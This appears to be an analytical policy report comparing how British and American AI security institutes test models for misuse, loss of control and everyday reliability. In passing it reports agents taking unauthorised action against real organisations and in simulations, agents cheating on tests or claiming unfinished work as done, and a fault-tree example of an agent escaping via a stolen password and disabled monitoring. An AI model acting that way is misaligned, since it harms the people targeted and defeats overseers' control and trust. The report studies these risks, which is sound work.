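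An institute with the security scope needs both kinds of evidence, because it also has to find out how often a model does something forbidden of its own accord. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* notes that a model may misbehave so rarely that a small test misses it. If a model misbehaved once in 10,000 runs, a test with 500 runs would have only about a 5% chance of catching it. AISI wants better ways of finding such rare behaviour, and people who test ordinary reliability could use them for much the same purpose.

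### METR's 50% and 80% measures

METR measures the length of task an agent can complete. Like AISI in its hacking tests, it defines a task's length as the time a human expert would take. It gives the agent a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security, and runs each one six times. It then fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve reaches 50%, and the *80% time horizon* is the length at which it reaches 80%. Both refer to the human expert's time, and the agent usually takes much less.

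In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon (the length of task it completes half the time) of at least 16 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* puts the model's 80% horizon at about three hours. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore cut the task length by a factor of at least five.

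METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. METR (2026) had expanded its task set to 228 in January, but only 31 of the tasks took eight hours or longer. In March, METR (2026) warned that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models mastered more of the tasks. Correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The figure for Mythos Preview is good evidence that the model can do some very long tasks, but not that its horizon is 16 hours rather than 12 or 30.

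In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that a graph with a success threshold of only 50% does not measure reliable performance. He is right, and a hospital should pay little attention to the 16-hour figure. But his objection is a weaker reason for everyone to calm down, because a criminal who can retry may be satisfied with a tool that works half the time.

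For a business, even 80% is usually too low, since one task in five would still go wrong. The METR note points out that some work needs a success rate of at least 98% before it is worth automating. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because it would need about 300 tasks of each length and has only 228 altogether. Its curve can still illustrate how far the horizon might fall. Ignoring refinements, the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is roughly

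$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ shows how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of three, $\beta$ is a little over 0.8, and the curve reaches 99% at about four minutes.

The four-minute figure is unreliable because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot fit the results for short and long tasks separately. METR acknowledges in its note that a model's 80% horizon can fall because the model has improved at long tasks. To measure how reliable a model is on short tasks, an institute would have to test it on many more of them, rather than use a curve that METR drew mainly to track progress on long ones.

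METR has since updated its figures with results from longer and more open-ended tasks, published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Models did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

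### How the tests differ in design

A test of a model's most dangerous capabilities and a test of a product's everyday reliability differ in more than the number of trials.

| | Dangerous capability | Everyday reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The best an expert attacker can devise | A fair sample of ordinary requests |
| Object | Often a model with its safeguards removed | A whole product in use |
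| Result that matters most | The best one | The average, and how much results vary |
| Publication | Often restricted | Normally open |

Suppose there are three ways to ask a model to write a program that finds weak points in a network, and they succeed 10%, 30% and 90% of the time. Of the IT staff who use the model to protect their own networks, 60% ask in the first way, 30% in the second and 10% in the third, so their average success rate is 24%. A hacker who looks for the best wording can succeed 90% of the time. From the same results, a misuse tester would therefore report 90% and a reliability tester 24%.

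AISI works hard to find the equivalent of that 90%. It pairs experts on hacking with experts on AI because automated tests often miss the most a model can do. Its staff also write better instructions, build tools for the agents and sometimes train models further on the tasks. A reliability tester has to avoid this, because if she improved the instructions until the agent got every refund right, she would learn little about how it performs when a tired clerk types half a sentence.

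Ordinary inputs can be hard to obtain. Companies that run AI products have records of what people ask, but those records are private, and a tester who invents typical requests may write them more carefully than real users do. In 2026 AISI released RealityTest, which tests whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. AISI based the tests on how real users put the question, in both speech and text and in five languages. A dosing test could similarly start with the notes that nurses actually write.

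Misuse testers often remove a model's safeguards because a criminal may find a way around them, or may be able to remove them if the developer lets people download the model. The test then shows how much harm the safeguards prevent. Running such a test is also risky. AISI has disclosed that its own agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine evaluation of hacking ability. In October it described what it had done to make its test systems more secure and what it still had to do.

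A test of the model alone could overstate or understate the risk in a hospital. The hospital's software might catch a bad dose before a nurse saw it, or it might spoil a correct answer by mixing up two patients' records. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* suggests measuring the proportion of required checks done before their deadlines. If a pharmacist must approve each of 200 doses before a nurse gives it, and approves 180 in time, the figure is 90%. That doesn't show whether the pharmacist noticed mistakes, so testers would also have to plant some. The paper also recommends calculating the full cost per success, which can be high even when each attempt seems cheap. The full cost includes failed attempts, repairs and the time people spend checking.

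Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that results from test sets like METR's greatly overstate how long a task AI can complete in real research. He bases this on figures from OpenAI and Google about AI use inside those companies, where the work is much messier. The comparison with METR is imperfect because the companies supplied the figures themselves and their staff chose which tasks to give the AI. But METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. An institute that wanted to advise hospitals would need at least some tests in real workplaces.

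Institutes restrict publication of misuse tests because a description of a successful attack can help the next attacker. AISI says it cannot publish all its methods and aims, and its agenda leaves out the details of its work on dual-use science. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) announced that the US centre and AISI had found security problems in the two companies' systems, but left the companies to describe what they had fixed. Outsiders therefore have to take some of the institutes' most important findings on trust.

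Reliability testers can normally publish how often a system failed and how they measured it, since a criminal gains little from knowing that an agent muddles hotel bookings. They may still have to keep the questions secret. If a developer trains its next model on them, the model may score well only because its training data included the answers. METR publishes its data and the code for its analysis but keeps some tasks private. AISI likewise released AgentHarm, its test of whether agents will carry out harmful tasks, but held some tasks back for checking new models.

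### Tests that serve both scopes

Tests of whether safeguards hold are useful for both kinds of harm. A persistent attacker can exploit a filter that only occasionally lets a dangerous request through, and filters also block legitimate requests by mistake. If a filter blocks one legitimate request in 200, a hospital pharmacist who asks 20 questions a day about overdoses will be wrongly refused about once every ten working days. Tightening the filter would help against the attacker but could make the pharmacist's job harder, so a tester should report both error rates. AISI plans to measure how much safeguards inconvenience users as well as how well they work.

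With AgentHarm, AISI found that leading models complied surprisingly often with malicious requests, even when nobody tried to trick them. When a plain request is enough, testers can find the weakness without an expert attacker, and an attacker's inputs differ little from an ordinary user's.

Tests of hijacking can also serve both scopes. Besides planting an attacker's commands in the files an agent reads, a tester could add harmless lines that merely look like instructions and check whether the agent obeys them. This would take little extra work once the simulated office and its files existed. Checking agents for cheating also serves both scopes, since an agent that cheats on a hacking test may also tell an employer that it has finished work it never did.

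AISI has also studied ordinary use directly, for example by measuring how much AI helps people with common office tasks. It found that how users phrase requests affects *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with people when it shouldn't. A doctor who types "this dose is right, isn't it?" might get a worse answer than one who asks what the dose should be, and a test with only neutral questions would miss this.

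AISI's agenda even lists "risks to human health or security due to unreliable outputs" among the large-scale risks the institute wants to follow. But for that part of its work, the institute plans to gather data on how people use AI, interview them, and observe AI in the field. These methods could reveal that nurses distrust their dosing software, or that hospitals are adopting it faster than anyone realised, but establishing whether the software gets fewer than one dose in 1,000 wrong would require running the 3,000 trials.

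## How the scope changes staff, money and partners

An institute needs pharmacists and hospital records to run 3,000 trials of dosing software, but it needs hackers to find one working cyberattack. AISI has built its teams and partnerships mainly around criminals, weapons and AI that escapes control, and the US centre has focused even more on national security. It is less clear how much their scope explains this focus, since both were already doing security work before they were renamed.

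### AISI's research agenda

In May 2025, three months after its renaming, AISI divided its research on particular risks into six areas.

| Research area | Subject | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | People who use AI to hack | Deliberate |
| Dual-use science | People who misuse AI that is good at science | Deliberate |
| Criminal misuse | People who use AI for other crimes | Deliberate |
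| Autonomous systems | AI that acts harmfully without meaningful human oversight | Mainly loss of control |
| Societal resilience | The effects of widespread use of AI | Mixed |
| Human influence | AI that manipulates, persuades or deceives people | Mixed |

AISI said it chose subjects by asking whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI made it worse, and whether a government research body was best placed to work on solutions. None of these criteria concerns intent, so a fault in a model shared by hundreds of hospitals could meet all of them.

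AISI began its societal resilience work in 2025, the same year it became a "security" institute. This is the only area in which it mentions unreliable outputs. AISI said the work would focus on sectors where people encounter AI that they cannot necessarily control or consent to, a description that fits the tenants rejected by a letting agent's software. But its researchers mostly study how people use AI, not how often it fails.

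Some of the skills that AISI needs for loss of control come from engineers who study accidents. Its staff use *fault tree analysis*, a method from the nuclear and aviation industries, in which an engineer starts with a disaster and works backwards through the failures that would have to combine to cause it. Suppose that an agent could copy a model out of a developer's servers only if it obtained a password, a monitoring program missed what it was doing, and a filter on outgoing traffic failed. With invented chances of one in 10, one in 20 and one in 50, and if the three are independent, the chance of all three is

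$$\frac{1}{10}\times\frac{1}{20}\times\frac{1}{50}=\frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

If the password also lets the agent switch off the monitoring program, the chance rises to one in 500. Aircraft engineers look for similar connections, such as a single fire that could cut both the main and backup controls.

Other parts of the agenda need expertise that would be of little use to a hospital. AISI's alignment researchers want to prove mathematically that some ways of training an AI system would make it honest, even if it became much more capable than people. One idea is to have two AI systems debate a question in front of a judge who knows less than they do. But a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument so tangled that an honest one would need exponentially longer to refute it. AISI looks for specialists in complexity theory, game theory and learning theory to work on problems like this.

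AISI has since reorganised some of these teams. In 2025 it published its work on AI control under a separate heading. According to its job advert *Sub Team Lead*, by 2026 the control researchers belonged to a larger "red team", which attacks systems to find their weaknesses. This suits the security scope, because someone good at getting past safeguards can play either a criminal or a hostile AI. In another advert, AISI invited engineers to work on "agentic controls and forensics" for systems more than a year away.

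### The criminal misuse team and the security partners

AISI's clearest staffing change in February 2025 was the new criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. The police and the security services help the team develop scenarios of how criminals might use AI to harm people in Britain.

One of the team's tests started with requests for technical help with crime, such as how to embezzle from a company without its auditors noticing. Some were openly criminal and others could have had an innocent purpose. AISI reworded or repeated them to make a larger set, gave them to various models, and used another AI model to grade each answer as a refusal, a substantial answer or an unsubstantial one. A high proportion of substantial answers suggests that the developer has not trained the model well enough to refuse.

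That doesn't show how much the answers would help an embezzler, who might have found the same advice online. AISI acknowledged that the test used only text, asked only one question at a time, and measured only whether the models were willing to answer. It planned to compare people using AI with people using internet search, and to look at fake voices and images. In 2026 it published a method for measuring how much AI models could help with three more complicated cases of fraud and cybercrime.

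Police officers have seen how real fraudsters work, so they can tell AISI whether a hypothetical fraud is plausible. Besides the partners in Kyle's letter, AISI's agenda lists the Laboratory for AI Security Research and "the national security community", but no regulator of health, housing or transport.

AISI's leaders have similar connections. Adam Beaumont, its director before Henry de Zoete, had been the chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the advisory board includes people from national security as well as computer scientists. But AISI's chief scientist and research director had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and by mid-2026 it had more than 100 technical staff from companies, universities and charities, so it is hardly a branch of the intelligence services.

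### What AISI has published since the renaming

Between the renaming and 26 October 2026, AISI published 72 blog posts, grouped below by the main subject of their titles and summaries.

| Main subject | 2025, after the renaming | 2026, to 26 October | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse, including hacking and safeguards | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| Loss of control, including alignment | 7 | 12 | 19 |
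| Influence on people and everyday use of AI | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Testing methods, tools, partnerships and general news | 13 | 12 | 25 |

The institute published nearly equal numbers of posts on misuse and loss of control, as one would expect if it had the security scope. With the narrow scope, it would have had little reason to publish most of the 19 posts on loss of control.

None of the 72 posts is mainly about how often a deployed product fails in ordinary use. A few come close, such as the studies of voters, sycophancy and office tasks. AISI also developed a way for testers to check how reliably AI models grade other models' answers, but this is not a study of products.

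The counts are a rough guide, since a short notice about a partnership counts as much as a year of laboratory work. Several posts could also go in a different row. For example, cheating in tests of hacking ability counts here as loss of control, but it could be treated as a problem of testing methods. Moving a handful of posts could easily put either misuse or loss of control clearly ahead. The list leaves out research papers that had no blog post and anything AISI keeps secret. Because AISI withholds details of its work on weapons, the true share of misuse is probably higher.

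None of the institute's 25 blog posts from before the renaming is about ordinary failures such as miscalculated doses either, even though its founding paper defined safety broadly. In May 2024, the institute reported tests of hacking, chemistry, biology, agents and safeguards.

### Grants and the budget

AISI's grant programme for alignment is larger than its programme for systemic safety, which funded work on AI's effects on society. In February 2026, AISI announced that it was funding 60 alignment projects and that new partners had brought the total funding to £27m. The systemic safety programme opened in October 2024, offered up to £200,000 per applicant and had 20 winners by April 2025. If each winner received one grant, it paid out at most about £4m. AISI has not mentioned a second round on its blog.

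The comparison exaggerates the difference in AISI's own spending, since the £27m includes other organisations' money. Some alignment research could also make everyday products more reliable. A method that stops an agent from claiming it has finished work it hasn't done would help offices as well as governments. A proof about honest debates between superhuman systems is less likely to help users such as nurses soon.

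AISI has about £66m a year to spend and priority access to more than £1.5bn worth of public computing facilities. The government's 2025 spending review gave it £240m, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. In the autumn of 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, added another £120m, but HM Treasury's announcement, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), doesn't give the period it covers. The extra money would raise AISI's annual budget by about 60% if spread over three years, or nearly triple it if spent in one.

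*Budget Bytes* (2026), by the trade association techUK, puts the government's new spending on AI security at more than £415m: £120m for AISI, £165m for biosecurity, £60m for a "cyber shield" that would use AI agents to defend against attacks, and £70m for a centre to look for weaknesses in the country's computer systems. OpenAI and Anthropic's contribution of up to £200m to the biosecurity laboratory is in credits for using their models, so the laboratory cannot use it to pay scientists.

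The Budget also included £40m for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). That is more than half of AISI's regular annual budget, for harm that may have no human perpetrator. The unit fits the security scope well, but a hospital whose software miscalculated a dose would probably have to seek help elsewhere.

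Ordinary failures receive less attention in the package. The Treasury put £60m into a scheme that pays British companies to solve problems in health and care and in AI "security, assurance and safe adoption"; techUK gives the figure as £80m. Some of this could pay for better testing of hospital software. The Treasury also reported that the National Health Service was using AI to help analyse more than 210,000 chest X-rays a month, about a third of the total. It said the number of suspected lung cancers identified within 24 hours had risen by 11.5%, but it gave no error rate. If the AI misread one X-ray in 1,000, it would make about 210 errors a month, and the number that harmed patients would depend on how many of those errors doctors caught.

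The government has shown that it is willing to fund a separate body for a subject that does not fit a security institute. The same package gave the AI Economics Institute, which studies jobs, productivity and living standards, an extra £23m over three years. AISI had said it wanted to track threats to economic stability from changes in the labour market, but it no longer has to do all that work itself. Ministers could also fund a separate body to study unreliable AI, though that body would need access to companies' models as well as money.

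### The US centre and its borrowed experts

The US centre has about $10m a year, and its assigned tasks give it little reason to spend that money on everyday failures. The Commerce Department gave the centre six functions in June 2025, according to a summary by SSTI, an American non-profit that follows innovation policy. They include the national security tests and the work on foreign AI and foreign regulation that Lutnick had announced. The centre must also coordinate with other agencies, including the Defense Department and the intelligence services, and help write guidelines and voluntary standards. The guidelines are meant to "measure and improve the security of AI systems", not their reliability.

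Many of the centre's security partners joined before it was renamed. In November 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute, it set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members included the Defense Department, the National Security Agency, ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories, the agency responsible for protecting American infrastructure from cyberattacks, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

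The taskforce tests how AI affects nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cyber security, critical infrastructure and conventional weapons, among other subjects. NIST said the taskforce's purpose was to prevent adversaries from misusing American innovation, which suggests that most of the tests concern deliberate harm. The tests could also cover technical failure, because NIST mentioned public safety as well as national security, and "critical infrastructure" could include a power station whose software fails without an attacker.

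The centre can do more security work than $10m would normally buy because TRAINS members lend it experts and equipment. It can ask a national laboratory to check a model's advice on handling radioactive material, but to get 3,000 realistic dosing cases it would have to find another partner or pay for them itself. Even officials who thought the two tests equally important would therefore have a reason to start with the one on radioactive material.

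Journalists and campaigners disagreed about how much the renaming changed. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the centre's main role as more or less the same, because it would still test models and act as the industry's main contact in government. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, saw a move away from universities and civil society towards industry and national security. She also described an earlier change. While planning the institute in November 2023, NIST proposed a working group on society and technology, which became a group on safety and security.

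These accounts are compatible, because FedScoop compared the centre's duties immediately before and after the renaming, while Oduro, who works at the research organisation Data & Society, described a longer process. If she is right, the government had begun to set aside bias and other social questions under President Biden, well before Lutnick dropped "safety" from the name.

On 12 October 2026, Reuters relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. According to the version CNA carried, Lutnick had six months earlier invited two White House officials to manage the centre jointly with him: Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

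Moving the officials might make the centre's findings more useful to the president, but it also puts the work closer to someone whose main subject is cyber security. Losing three senior people would matter because the centre's entire budget of $10m a year would pay for about 33 people, at roughly $300,000 each for salary and other costs.

Eight days before that report, President Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, also helps lead it, so the group could take an interest in faulty products. Its powers were not yet clear. In MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*, Senator Mark Warner complained that it was unclear whether Clayton would develop safety standards or review the most advanced models.

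For technical failure, the American government was relying more on the companies. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported that the leaders of six large AI companies had promised "four layers of controls and audits" to make sure their models acted as intended, including checks by an outside firm and by each company's board. Read literally, that promise covers technical failure as well as deliberate harm, since a model that miscalculates a dose is not acting as intended. But the promise is voluntary, and a company that chooses its own auditor may prefer to check for failures it already knows how to fix.

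### Institutes in other countries

The Star reported that Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore had formed institutes similar to those in Britain and the United States. Their names are poor evidence of how broad their work is. Britain's AISI was already testing for misuse when it was called a safety institute, and it took on societal resilience after it became a security institute.

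The institutes have cooperated despite their different names. Australia's is still called an AI Safety Institute, and in May 2026 it agreed with AISI to share research findings and work on better ways of testing AI. Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety and security the following month. The institutes' international network, which used to have "safety institutes" in its title, is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name suits members who disagree about scope because measurement is part of all their work.

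In July 2025 the network reported on a joint test of agents that covered fraud, cyber security and leaks of sensitive information. Leaks are a good subject for joint tests between institutes with different mandates. An agent might send a customer's address to a thief who tricked it, or to the wrong colleague because it confused two people with the same name. Testers can use much of the same simulated office for both cases, so an institute that deals only with deliberate harm can share the cost with one that also deals with technical failure.

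The European Union differs in its powers, because the European Commission's AI Office has a legal right to test general-purpose models. But the AI Act applies to models on the European market, so it would be of little help with a model that an American company had released only to American organisations, which was the situation AISI faced in September 2026.

### Seventeen days

AISI's security work had earlier helped it gain unusual access. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Claude Mythos Preview, and it published its findings six days after the model was announced. A company worried about what hackers might do with a model has good reason to consult government hacking specialists, especially if they work closely with the intelligence services of an allied country.

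But a model that interests British security officials also interests American ones. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to British testers until the US government had tested them. The request came from Cairncross's office, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An American official said the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before its partners received the models. He added that the companies were American and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

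AISI's experience that month was less consistent than his explanation suggests. It had tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it, but Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1, saying it was available only to a set of US organisations. When Politico's story appeared, Kelly (2026), in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted it as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed to Bloomberg that the request had been made, but that the government played down its likely effect.

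Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that the White House reversed its position on 11 October, 17 days after Politico's report. The interruption may have lasted longer than that, since AISI was already without Mythos 5.1 when Politico published. AISI kept working meanwhile, and on 28 September it published its finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's previous models.

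The narrower mandate does not seem to be why AISI lost access, because the American official's reason applied to the models, whatever the British testers planned to do with them. Earlier in 2026 the US government had stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, which would have included British testers who studied hotel bookings.

The scope affects how much a delay matters. AISI tests hacking ability partly so that people can prepare before criminals get hold of a model, and 17 days could be a large part of the time available. If a hospital takes three months to install a new model, a reliability tester who starts 17 days late still has more than ten weeks. The tester could even start after the model went on sale, though the developer would then have to fix any faults in a product already in use.

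The episode also showed how little AISI's money helps with access. AISI has about eight times the US centre's budget, but American officials could put their own tests first because the companies were in their country. Spending more on pharmacists or hackers would not remove that advantage.

### How much the scope explains

The British and American governments both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names and emphasised national security, but the institutes' budgets diverged after 2025. Britain promised its institute another £120m, while the American institute's budget stayed at about $10m. An institute's scope may influence what its money buys, but these governments evidently decided how much to give it for other reasons.

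AISI's blog shows the same pattern. The institute's agenda did not formally change between 2025 and 2026, but over periods of roughly equal length, posts on misuse rose from seven to 13 and posts on loss of control from seven to 12. A simpler explanation is that models became much better at hacking. Agents also began to attack real organisations, including during one of AISI's own tests, so any institute with access to those models would have had more to write about.

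British politics changed at the same time. In July 2026 Burnham became prime minister and promoted Narayan to the cabinet as its first minister for AI, as Akin's *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026) reports. Two days later the government published its plan to break up the science ministry. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, warned that moving responsibilities around would increase uncertainty and reduce focus. If AISI publishes less in 2027, the reorganisation could be the cause even if the institute's scope stays the same.

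The reorganisation might also bring AISI closer to ordinary failures. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the Cabinet Office now has both the institute and responsibility for the use of AI across the civil service. Officials buying a system to sort benefit claims may soon want to know how often it makes mistakes, and the people who know most about testing AI will be in the same department. The officials could ask for help without AISI changing its name, although its staff would have to take time from other work.

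The mandate probably explains some of the differences. AISI gained its criminal misuse team as part of the renaming, when ministers also told it not to focus on bias. The US centre now has to assess foreign rivals and oppose regulation abroad, tasks that the name "safety institute" would not suggest. In each case, the government gave a specific instruction and the institute had to find people to carry it out.

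Hiring also makes a mandate hard to reverse. Suppose AISI had 100 researchers and replaced 15 a year with reliability researchers. After two years, at most 30 of the 100 would be reliability researchers, and the rest would still mostly know about hacking, weapons and control. A minister who widened the scope would have to wait for the new staff or pay for extra ones.
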